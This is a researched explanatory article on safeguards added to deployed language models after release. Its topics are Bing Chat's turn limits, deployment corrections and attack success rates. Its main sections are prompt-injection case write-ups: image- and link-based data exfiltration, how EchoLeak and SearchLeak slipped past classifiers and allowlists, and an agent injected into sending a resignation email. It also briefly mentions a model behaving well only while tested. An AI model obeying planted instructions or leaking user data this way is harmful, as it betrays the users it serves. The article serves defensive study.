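# Retrofitted safeguards after unanticipated capabilities surfaced in deployed language models

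## How capabilities surface after release

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. In learning this, it picks up many skills, such as translating, writing code and holding a conversation. Developers don't program these skills in individually, so nobody has a full list of them. A capability is anything a model can do, whether or not its developer intended it or tested for it. Some capabilities and weaknesses are discovered only after release, when the public is using the model and outside researchers are attacking it.

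A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful behaviour by a model, or harmful use of it, less likely or less damaging. Developers add pre-launch safeguards before releasing a model or feature, and retrofitted safeguards after release, in response to something that surfaced in use or in outside testing.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is an early and fairly mild case. It launched to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI staff had been testing the underlying model, GPT-4, with attacks since late summer 2022, and that a separate team then ran many rounds of attacks on the chat product itself. A problem still appeared within about a week of launch. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in conversations of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that strayed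 from the tone its designers wanted. The same post said the company "didn't fully envision" people chatting with a search engine for entertainment.

Microsoft quickly applied a crude fix on 17 February, capping chats at five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, as it announced in a second post of *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn was one question and one reply. The chatbot also stopped discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Microsoft then began to loosen the caps, raising the daily limit to 60 turns within days and to 100 on 24 February, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) records. It also raised the limit per conversation to six.

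In a forum post on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before Bing Chat launched, a user in India described the chatbot misbehaving in a quiet preview. Simon Willison points to this early warning in *Notes from Bing Chat*.

### Training and testing

A developer builds a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of text. For Claude Opus 5, this included public web pages, private datasets and synthetic text from other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that behaves as its developer wants. One common method rewards the model for answers that people prefer. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that this steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them. Someone may therefore still find a capability that post-training has suppressed.

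Developers test snapshots of the model during training. At Anthropic, these include a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which gives an idea of the worst the model could do. Red teams, who attack a system to find its faults, look for ways around the safeguards. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an example of protection planned in advance. The company treated all three models in the family as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and matched the launch safeguards to those ratings.

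Testing only samples a model's behaviour, so it can miss a good deal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and now old model. None of their three scoring methods counted any successes in the baseline run. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, so half may be too high.

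### Context windows, tools and agents

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. When someone typed a question into Bing, the system sent the model that question, the recent conversation, standing instructions from Microsoft (now usually called a system prompt) and text from the top search results. The search results, which strangers had written, arrived in the same window as Microsoft's instructions.

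An agent is a model that acts through tools it can operate, such as a browser, an email account or a code terminal. An agent that goes wrong may delete files or send money, rather than just produce bad text as a chatbot would.

Two common kinds of attack differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as altering the wording of a harmful request that the system should refuse, or changing the system's settings, until the system complies. In a prompt injection, a term Willison coined in September 2022, someone plants instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in outside content, such as a web page or an email, and then the user is usually the victim.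 In Anthropic's example, an agent has to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send out the company's recent internal messages.

OpenAI also counts direct prompt injection, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

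### Two routes to a late discovery

O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe two ways that a released model can end up posing risks. They were concerned with catastrophes, but their account also applies to less serious failures, such as rude chatbots.

In the first case, the risk was there at launch and testing missed it. The paper gives several reasons to expect this. Testing methods are immature, and the range of possible uses is too wide to cover. Some dangers appear only outside the laboratory, where the model interacts with other software and people with bad intentions, and others take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Testing seems to have simply missed the problems in Bing's long conversations, and deception isn't needed to explain why.

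The second route is a change to the product after launch. The developer ships an update, lengthens the context window or connects the model to tools, and outside programmers find new ways to build on it. Such changes can arrive much faster than a new model, which takes months to develop, and pre-launch tests cannot cover a setup that did not yet exist. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company raises the number of requests a customer may send per hour but leaves the model unchanged. Home-made agents that used to run out of requests a few minutes into each hour now work, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

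That scenario also shows why "new capability" is often the wrong description. A model may turn out to do something nobody had seen it do, but indirect prompt injection relies on an old ability, following instructions, which is what assistants are built to do. The ability becomes dangerous when the developer lets the model read strangers' text and act on a user's accounts. In many jailbreaks, the developer foresaw the danger and built a safeguard, but the safeguard failed. Microsoft, for example, was already measuring jailbreaks on Bing as a known category of harm.

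The right fix depends on why the capability surfaced. If an existing ability has gained new reach, the developer can restrict that reach without changing the model. If a safeguard failed, the developer has to strengthen or replace it. If nobody knew about the ability, the developer has to measure it first, which tends to be slow.

### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues call the measures a developer can take after release "deployment corrections", and sort them into five kinds.

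| Correction | What the developer limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restriction | Who may use the model | OpenAI blocked access from Italy |
| Access frequency limit | How much people may use it | Microsoft capped Bing at 50 turns a day |
| Capability or feature restriction | What the model can take in or put out | Microsoft made Bing start afresh after five turns |
| Use case restriction | What people may use it for | A developer's policy bars high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars |
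| Shutdown | Whether anyone can use it | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output |

Capability restrictions include filters on a model's answers and retraining meant to remove a dangerous skill. Limits on an agent's tools count as use-case restrictions. Developers can combine these restrictions, as Microsoft did with Bing, or exempt some customers, such as emergency services.

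Around these measures the authors build a process in four stages, which they borrow from the way security teams handle computer break-ins.

- Preparation: the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a response, decides who has the authority to act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers whose service cannot simply stop.
- Monitoring: staff keep testing the released model, watch what goes in and comes out, and follow user reports and the press.
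- Execution: the developer judges how serious the incident is, alerts the relevant authorities, applies the correction and switches customers to the fallbacks.
- Follow-up: engineers repair the model and restore service, and the company reviews what happened and revises its plans.

Some decisions have to be automatic. A filter must block a dangerous answer without waiting for approval, because the user would otherwise see the answer before a person could review it. When there is more time, preparation mostly reduces argument. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, credited preparation with reducing red tape when Bing needed fixing.

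Developers may have little incentive to use these measures. Tay had been online for 16 hours and Galactica, which Meta withdrew because it made things up, for three days, so few customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate once a model is built into thousands of other products and a competitor is ready to take the business. The process also requires the developer to still control the model, so it does not work for open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still lists deployment corrections among the field's unsolved problems.

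### Four yardsticks

We can compare repairs by how quickly the first protection arrived, how many products it reached, how many attacks still work, and how much it hindered legitimate users.

Time to first mitigation is the number of days between a private report or public discovery and the first safeguard that reached users. It depends heavily on the starting date chosen: Bing's cap came ten days after the launch, but 86 days after the forum post in November. The measure also stops at the first safeguard, however crude, and a full repair may take much longer.

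Coverage across products is the share of a developer's products and model versions that a safeguard protects. One model may run in a chat app, a browser extension and a programming interface (API) that other companies build on, and a fix in one may not reach the others. In the documentation for its Mythos 5 model, Anthropic wrote that it had largely fixed some child safety weaknesses by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and was working on a training fix for later models. A business that uses the model through the API with its own system prompt, or none, does not get that update.

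The remaining attack success rate is the share of attacks that still succeed once the safeguard is on. It has to be a rate because nobody expects the safeguard to stop every attack. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that prompt injection can't be prevented in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

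Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they use the same definition of success, the same range of harmful goals and the same conditions for the attacker, and if both measurements are sound. They liken the usual mistake to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. The scoring method alone can change the result. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three models. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when an AI judge looked for a specific and convincing answer. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

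Developers often omit the figures. VentureBeat compared the disclosures for three models and found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave prompt injection scores without breaking them down by product or number of attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 reported improvement over earlier models but no absolute rates.

Safeguards can hinder harmless use through false refusals (blocking harmless requests), slower service and lost features. Microsoft defended its cap on Bing conversations with usage data, saying that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. By that measure the disruption was small, but almost all of it fell on people who used Bing for long, exploratory chats, a use Microsoft had just described as a promising surprise.

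### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The chance of at least one success over repeated attempts is one minus the chance that every attempt fails, so a small success rate per attempt adds up quickly. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

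Anthropic tested GPT-5.6 Sol on indirect prompt injections that the security firm Gray Swan had collected in a public competition, and a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969^15), but the measured rate was 20.0%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, shows the same gap in another Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

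| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overshoots because 3.1% is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Attempts succeed fairly often in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so many later successes come in scenarios where an earlier attempt had already succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts succeed 14% of the time in 22 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 78. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 22 × 0.14 / 100, or 3.1%. After 15 attempts at each scenario, at least one has succeeded in about 90% of the 22 weak scenarios, or just under 20 of the 100, which is close to what Anthropic measured for Sol. The real distribution is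 surely less tidy, but differences in difficulty like these are enough to produce the gap.

Unequal difficulty always makes the true figure lower than the formula's. An attacker who learns from each failure raises it, but the Gray Swan set cannot measure that effect because its 1,130 attacks were fixed beforehand. The set also goes out of date, since the figure for Sol comes from the early 2026 edition and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August.

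Anthropic notes that real attackers seldom get many tries at one target, since each failure raises the risk of detection. But an attacker who poisons a single web page may get thousands of attempts, because each agent that reads the page is a new target.

It helps to know how many scenarios an attacker succeeded in at least once, as well as how many attempts succeeded. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each scenario in a test of Claude Opus 5, with the extra safeguards off. The attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on coding scenarios and 0.54% on scenarios where the model operates a computer screen. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the computer-screen successes all came from one scenario out of 14.

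## Blocking data theft through links and images

Blocking the route through which stolen data leaves can make many prompt injections less harmful without changing the model. In 2023, researchers found the same route open in chat products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies blocked it in different ways, and some were still fixing variants of the flaw in 2026.

### How an image carries data out

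Chat products usually let a model format its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the model writes its web address, and the user's browser fetches the picture as soon as the answer appears. The browser sends the whole address, including any extra text at the end, to the site that hosts the picture, and most sites log the addresses people request.

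Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page where an attacker has planted instructions. The model follows them and writes the address of a picture on the attacker's server, with a summary of the conversation added to the end of the address. The browser requests the picture, and the attacker reads the summary in the server's log. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the picture can be a single invisible pixel, as SecurityWeek noted in December 2023. An ordinary link can leak data in the same way, but only if somebody clicks it.

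OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) breaks such attacks into a source, which is a way to influence the model, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the sink is the display of images. Blocking it protects the user when the model fails to resist an injection, though it doesn't make the model harder to inject, and an attacker could still make it give false answers. The model's resistance can fail often. OpenAI describes a malicious email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing.

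### One flaw, several companies

Roman Samoilenko found the flaw in ChatGPT in late March 2023, and Willison (2023) drew attention to it on 14 April in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, found it independently a few days after Samoilenko and then reported it to one company after another. Because he sent them much the same report, we can compare how they handled it.

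| Product | Reported | First fix | Days | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 | Browser rule against outside images |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 9 April 2023 | By 21 December 2023 | At most 256 | Address check, in the web app only |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 14 | User clicks to show a picture |
| Azure AI Playground (Microsoft) | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 51 | Pictures no longer displayed |
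| Bard (Google) | 19 September 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | At most 30 | Apparently a filter on addresses |
| NotebookLM (Google) | 4 December 2023 | By 19 April 2024 | At most 137 | Image leak closed, method not given |

Rehberger's posts give different dates for the Bing Chat fix. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* gives 15 June 2023, the day Microsoft told Rehberger that a fix was in place. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, from early 2026, gives May 2023. The June date is probably safer because it comes from a timeline written at the time. But Microsoft may have switched the fix on in May and reported it later, in which case the wait for the fix was between 23 and 53 days.

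Engineering seems to account for little of Google's delay in fixing data leaks. NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about one's own documents, was still leaking data after 132 days, so Rehberger published the flaw in Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024). Google contacted Rehberger and released a fix within five days. Google's official reporting channel also gave no date for a fix to AI Studio, another of its products. Rehberger then tagged Google's Logan Kilpatrick on X, and Embrace The Red records a fix within 24 hours.

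### Browser rules and disabled images

Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat used a Content Security Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser with the page. One rule lists the sites from which the browser may load images. A model following injected instructions can still write the attacker's address, but the browser won't request it. Microsoft left four Bing addresses on the list so that the chatbot could still show pictures it had created, but users could no longer see pictures hosted elsewhere. Rehberger's earlier attacks stopped working, although Microsoft may have made other changes that were not visible from outside.

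The rule fails if the list includes an address that an attacker can use. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* explains that Bard already had a list when Rehberger tested it, but the list allowed every address ending in google.com. Google lets anyone run small programs at one of those addresses, and Rehberger wrote one that saved incoming requests to a document. The browser loaded the program's address as an image because the list allowed it. Google fixed the leak without changing the list, and Bard continued to display images. Rehberger guessed that Google had started to filter out addresses containing conversation data.

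A simpler fix is to stop displaying images altogether. In the Azure AI Playground, a Microsoft site for trying out models, Microsoft seems to have done this by inserting a single space into the Markdown notation, so that the browser showed text instead of a picture. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* rates the flaw as only medium in severity. The Playground couldn't yet fetch outside content, so a victim would usually have had to paste in the malicious text. The fix stops automatic leaks through Markdown images, but it also blocks every useful picture. A fix aimed at one notation can also miss images written in another. In AI Studio, Rehberger got the model to write its images in HTML, the language of web pages, and Google had to turn those into plain text too.

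As a compromise, Anthropic required Claude users to click "Show Image" before the browser fetched anything, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. The fix kept images available and took two weeks, the shortest wait in the table. Data can still leak if the user clicks, and few people would think to inspect an image's address first. In January 2024, Amazon stopped one of its products from giving links at all. Willison noted that Microsoft 365 Chat apparently did the same.

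### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI at first declined to act. According to Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins*, a post from May 2023, the company replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme in early 2023, so the whole exchange took place by email. In September, Rehberger sent the company a draft showing a worse version of the attack and got only an automated reply, according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*.

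OpenAI's position in April 2023 had some merit. Samoilenko's attack depended on tricking a user into pasting malicious text into the chat, which made it less alarming than an attack from a web page. But plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside websites and services, were about to remove that requirement, and Rehberger told OpenAI so. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the Azure Playground even though it had the same limitation.

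Plugins also made the repair harder. Rehberger argued in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* that a fix would have been simple and inexpensive in April, but that more and more plugins had since begun relying on ChatGPT to display images from their own servers. A browser rule like Bing's would have broken those plugins. Rehberger didn't say how many plugins this affected, and OpenAI hasn't said whether they influenced its choice of fix. They may explain why it eventually checked addresses one at a time instead of blocking outside images.

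Meanwhile, the flaw grew more dangerous. An attacker could use custom instructions, a feature that adds a user's standing requests to every message, to leak every later conversation as well. Some plugins could turn a whole chat into a document or video, so the image address only had to contain a link to the result. In November, OpenAI began letting paying customers build their own versions of ChatGPT. Rehberger built one that posed as a game, asked players for an email address and password, and sent both to an outside server.

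Rehberger reported that Google Colab, a service for writing and running code in notebooks, could leak data through images. Colab's assistant could not yet read the contents of a notebook, but he expected Google to add that ability. Google closed the leak before adding it, though it paid no reward. When the assistant later began to read notebooks, Embrace The Red found that planted text could still inject instructions into it but could no longer make it send data out through an image.

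### OpenAI's address check

OpenAI's first safeguard appeared in December 2023, the day after Rehberger demonstrated the leak to an audience. When an answer contained an image, the ChatGPT web app sent the image's address to a checking service at OpenAI and loaded the image only if the service marked the address as safe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* found that the service rejected an address with personal data attached but let some other outside images through. OpenAI didn't publish the service's criteria.

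Rehberger then tried 36 picture addresses on one site, one for each letter and digit, and the service approved nine of them. An attacker could still spell out a few characters by requesting one picture for each, though this is slow and OpenAI could spot it in its logs. A bigger problem was that the app itself had to request the check, so OpenAI had to build it into each app separately, and the iPhone app didn't have it yet. Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and pointed out that OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites.

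The check was also too permissive with some sites. In October 2024, Rehberger reported several ways around it. One used a Microsoft cloud domain where customers can rent storage and read its access logs. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows that some of these gaps were still open in 2025. By then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier chats and stored memories, so one injection could expose those as well as the current conversation. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, more than two years after the first report.

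OpenAI explained the newer method in January 2026, in a paper and in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. ChatGPT loads the address if it is there; otherwise, the system either tells the model to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

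An address that was already public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Checking for this is a stronger test than asking whether a site is reputable. OpenAI notes that many trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can route a request through one. A short list of approved sites would also produce constant warnings, and people would learn to click through them. Matching the full address also catches the rented-storage trick, because a newly composed address won't be in the records even if other pages on the same domain are.

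The addresses a model chooses to visit can still leak some information. An attacker can publish a set of pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and have a prompt-injected model visit the ones that encode a secret. With 1,000 pages for each position in the message, two visits can convey any six-digit security code, since 1,000 × 1,000 is a million. Browsers make this harder because they may reuse a saved copy of a page instead of requesting it again, and requests can arrive out of order. Rehberger suggests that OpenAI also stop an agent from loading the same address twice in one session.

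Researchers at the security firm Radware used this kind of leak in an attack they named ZombieAgent. ChatGPT already refused to add data to an address, so they gave it ready-made addresses for individual characters, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. OpenAI patched the attack in December 2025, but Rehberger still considered the general approach workable after reading the paper.

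Users lose some convenience, because a harmless page that the crawler hasn't seen may trigger a warning or send the agent elsewhere. By March 2026, OpenAI had extended the same mechanism beyond the original web app to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, an agent that compiles reports. Rehberger still worries that an OpenAI developer could build a new feature without knowing that the check exists.

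### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could steal data from it by emailing the employee, an attack Aim called EchoLeak. When the employee next asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow its hidden instructions and put private information into an image address.

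This was almost two years after the Bing Chat report, and Microsoft had several defences in place. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how each one failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through.
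- Copilot removed links and images to outside sites from its answers. It recognised the most common Markdown notation but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
- A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. The approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given, so Teams passed the stolen data on.
- Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee. The email told it not to, supposedly for compliance reasons.

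The Teams loophole closely resembles the one in Bard. In both cases the company allowed a whole domain and overlooked a service on it that outsiders could use. According to Ravia, customers' administrators had no setting that would have stopped the attack, so customers depended entirely on Microsoft.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Aim's report to January 2025, the first repair work to April and the completed fix to May. Public disclosure followed on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the same disclosure date and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The exact days of the report and the fix are not public, but based on the months, the full repair came 90 to 150 days after the report. If the April work already protected some users, the first mitigation came 60 to 119 days after the report. Neither range is evidence that Microsoft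 had become faster since Bing Chat.

Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, put the delay at five months, roughly the time from the report to disclosure, and called it very long for a flaw of this kind. In Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Gruss says Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further security issues in May. The flaw's novelty only partly excuses the delay, since Microsoft had closed image leaks in two other products in 2023.

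Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked style of link from incoming outside email. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings, though Copilot may then miss a relevant email from a client or supplier.

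Aim, which sells protection against such attacks, describes EchoLeak as the first of its kind. That needs some qualification, because Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bard also sent out data without a click. Ravia argues that EchoLeak differs because Copilot could come across the email during ordinary work, whereas earlier victims had to direct the chatbot to the malicious content, or the attacker could take only very limited data.

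### Later repairs

Repairs to comparable leaks since then have also taken months.

| Flaw | Product | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90 to 150 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | 18 June 2025 | By 3 September 2025 | At most 77 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | 123 to 183 |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | About 76 to 105 |

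The ShadowLeak dates come from Radware, the ZombieAgent dates from Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, and the Reprompt dates from The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. OpenAI took much less than the eight months it needed in 2023. Microsoft was slower than it had been with Bing Chat and Azure. The comparison is rough, because the newer attacks often combine several weaknesses and take more work to resolve, and researchers may be more likely to publish cases that took a long time.

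Microsoft has also repeated some of its mistakes. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw that let an attacker take emails and files from Copilot's business search tool after a user clicked one genuine Microsoft link. Copilot neutralised images in its answers, but only after it had finished writing. Taler explains in *SearchLeak* (2026) that the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the request for the image had already gone out. As in EchoLeak, the browser rule failed because it allowed a site that would fetch an address on the attacker's behalf, in this case through Bing's image search. Taler recommends cleaning up the output before the browser displays it, and checking every approved site for services that fetch addresses on request. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

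Other companies still disagree about whether such leaks are a flaw. In 2025 a researcher reported an image leak in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and Google classed it as intended behaviour, according to Willison. In July 2026 a researcher used Claude's web tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic fixed this by removing the tool's ability to follow links it found on the pages it fetched.

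## Training agents to ignore instructions hidden in what they read

Blocking links and images closes one route for stolen data, but the model still follows the planted instructions. An agent that can send email or delete files can do damage without displaying an image. Developers have therefore also trained models to ignore instructions that arrive in web pages, emails and other outside text. Far fewer of these attacks succeed against newer models than against older ones, but no model has resisted all of them.

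### Early warnings

The security company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". Many apps built on GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, pasted a user's text below the developer's instructions. In September, the data scientist Riley Goodside published examples in which the user's text overrode those instructions, and Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection".

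In these early cases the user was the attacker, and the usual result was an embarrassing reply. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They planted instructions in outside content and showed that applications built on language models, including Bing Chat, would follow them.

Their paper appeared about two weeks after Bing Chat launched and nine months after Preamble's report. OpenAI therefore knew of the basic weakness before its model began reading web pages for Microsoft's users. Connecting the model to the web let strangers, as well as users, exploit that weakness.

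### Why models confuse instructions with data

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The application marks where the system prompt ends and where a web page begins, but these marks are also tokens in the sequence. Nothing in the software forces the model to follow instructions in the system prompt and ignore those in the web page. Training makes the model tend to do this, but an attacker can look for wording that overcomes the tendency.

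In a similar attack on databases, called SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the website passes them on as if its own programmers had written them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no boundary between instructions and data, because they predict the next token from all the text they are given.

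A model that ignored every instruction in outside text would be safer but much less useful, because people ask agents to follow the installation steps on a web page or do what a colleague requested in an email. The agent has to judge which instructions its user wants it to follow, and an attacker can make a planted instruction look legitimate.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, an April 2024 paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed a way to train this judgement. They argued that models too readily gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. Their hierarchy ranked the system prompt first, the user's messages second and tool outputs, such as web search results, last. When instructions conflicted, the model was supposed to follow the higher-ranking one.

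The researchers generated two kinds of training examples. In the first, the instructions at different levels were compatible. They split a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request, which taught it to keep following lower-ranking instructions that fitted the task.

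In the second kind, a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, and the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For web pages and other tool results, they treated every instruction as a conflict. This simplified training, but it ruled out acting on the installation steps and the colleague's email.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" reports that training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved its defence against system prompt extraction by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, even though the training examples included no jailbreaks, so the model had learned something more general than a list of known attacks. The retrained model also ignored or refused harmless requests more often, particularly ones that looked like attacks.

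OpenAI first offered outside programmers a model trained with this method in July 2024, when it released GPT-4o mini, more than two years after Preamble's report. OpenAI may have made smaller, unannounced changes before then. The safeguard was part of the model, so a business got it only by switching to GPT-4o mini or a later model.

The instruction hierarchy seems to stop attacks by users better than it stops instructions that third parties plant in what the model reads. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks succeeded far less often than indirect ones, although the two sets of attacks may have differed in difficulty. A user's attempt to override the system prompt openly conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, while a planted instruction can pass for part of the user's task.

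### The retraining loop for Atlas

OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, includes an agent that can click and type for the user. Atlas had safeguards at launch, but OpenAI kept looking for prompt injections that got past them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company automated this search and retrained the agent on the injections it found.

OpenAI built the attacker from a language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal. This suits long attacks, because an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has done what the attacker wanted. The process works as follows:

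1. The attacker model writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker studies the record, revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that the current version falls for.
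5. OpenAI releases the retrained agent to users and repeats the process.

In one test, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent read the email, followed the instructions inside and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen Atlas, and in December 2025 it announced that all Atlas users had received a retrained agent.

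The attacker model has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI also uses the records of these attacks to improve the protections around the agent, such as its monitoring and the safety instructions in its context window. If a real attacker targets Atlas, OpenAI can copy the technique and put it through the same process.

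It is hard to say how much the loop helped, because OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update. It also did not say how many days passed between finding the new attacks and releasing the repair, or whether the retrained agent had become more likely to ignore legitimate instructions. Retraining against one attacker model may also leave gaps that a different attacker would find. In the same post, OpenAI still advised people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible and to give it narrow, specific tasks.

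### A public competition

Gray Swan let outsiders attack many companies' models under the same rules in a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

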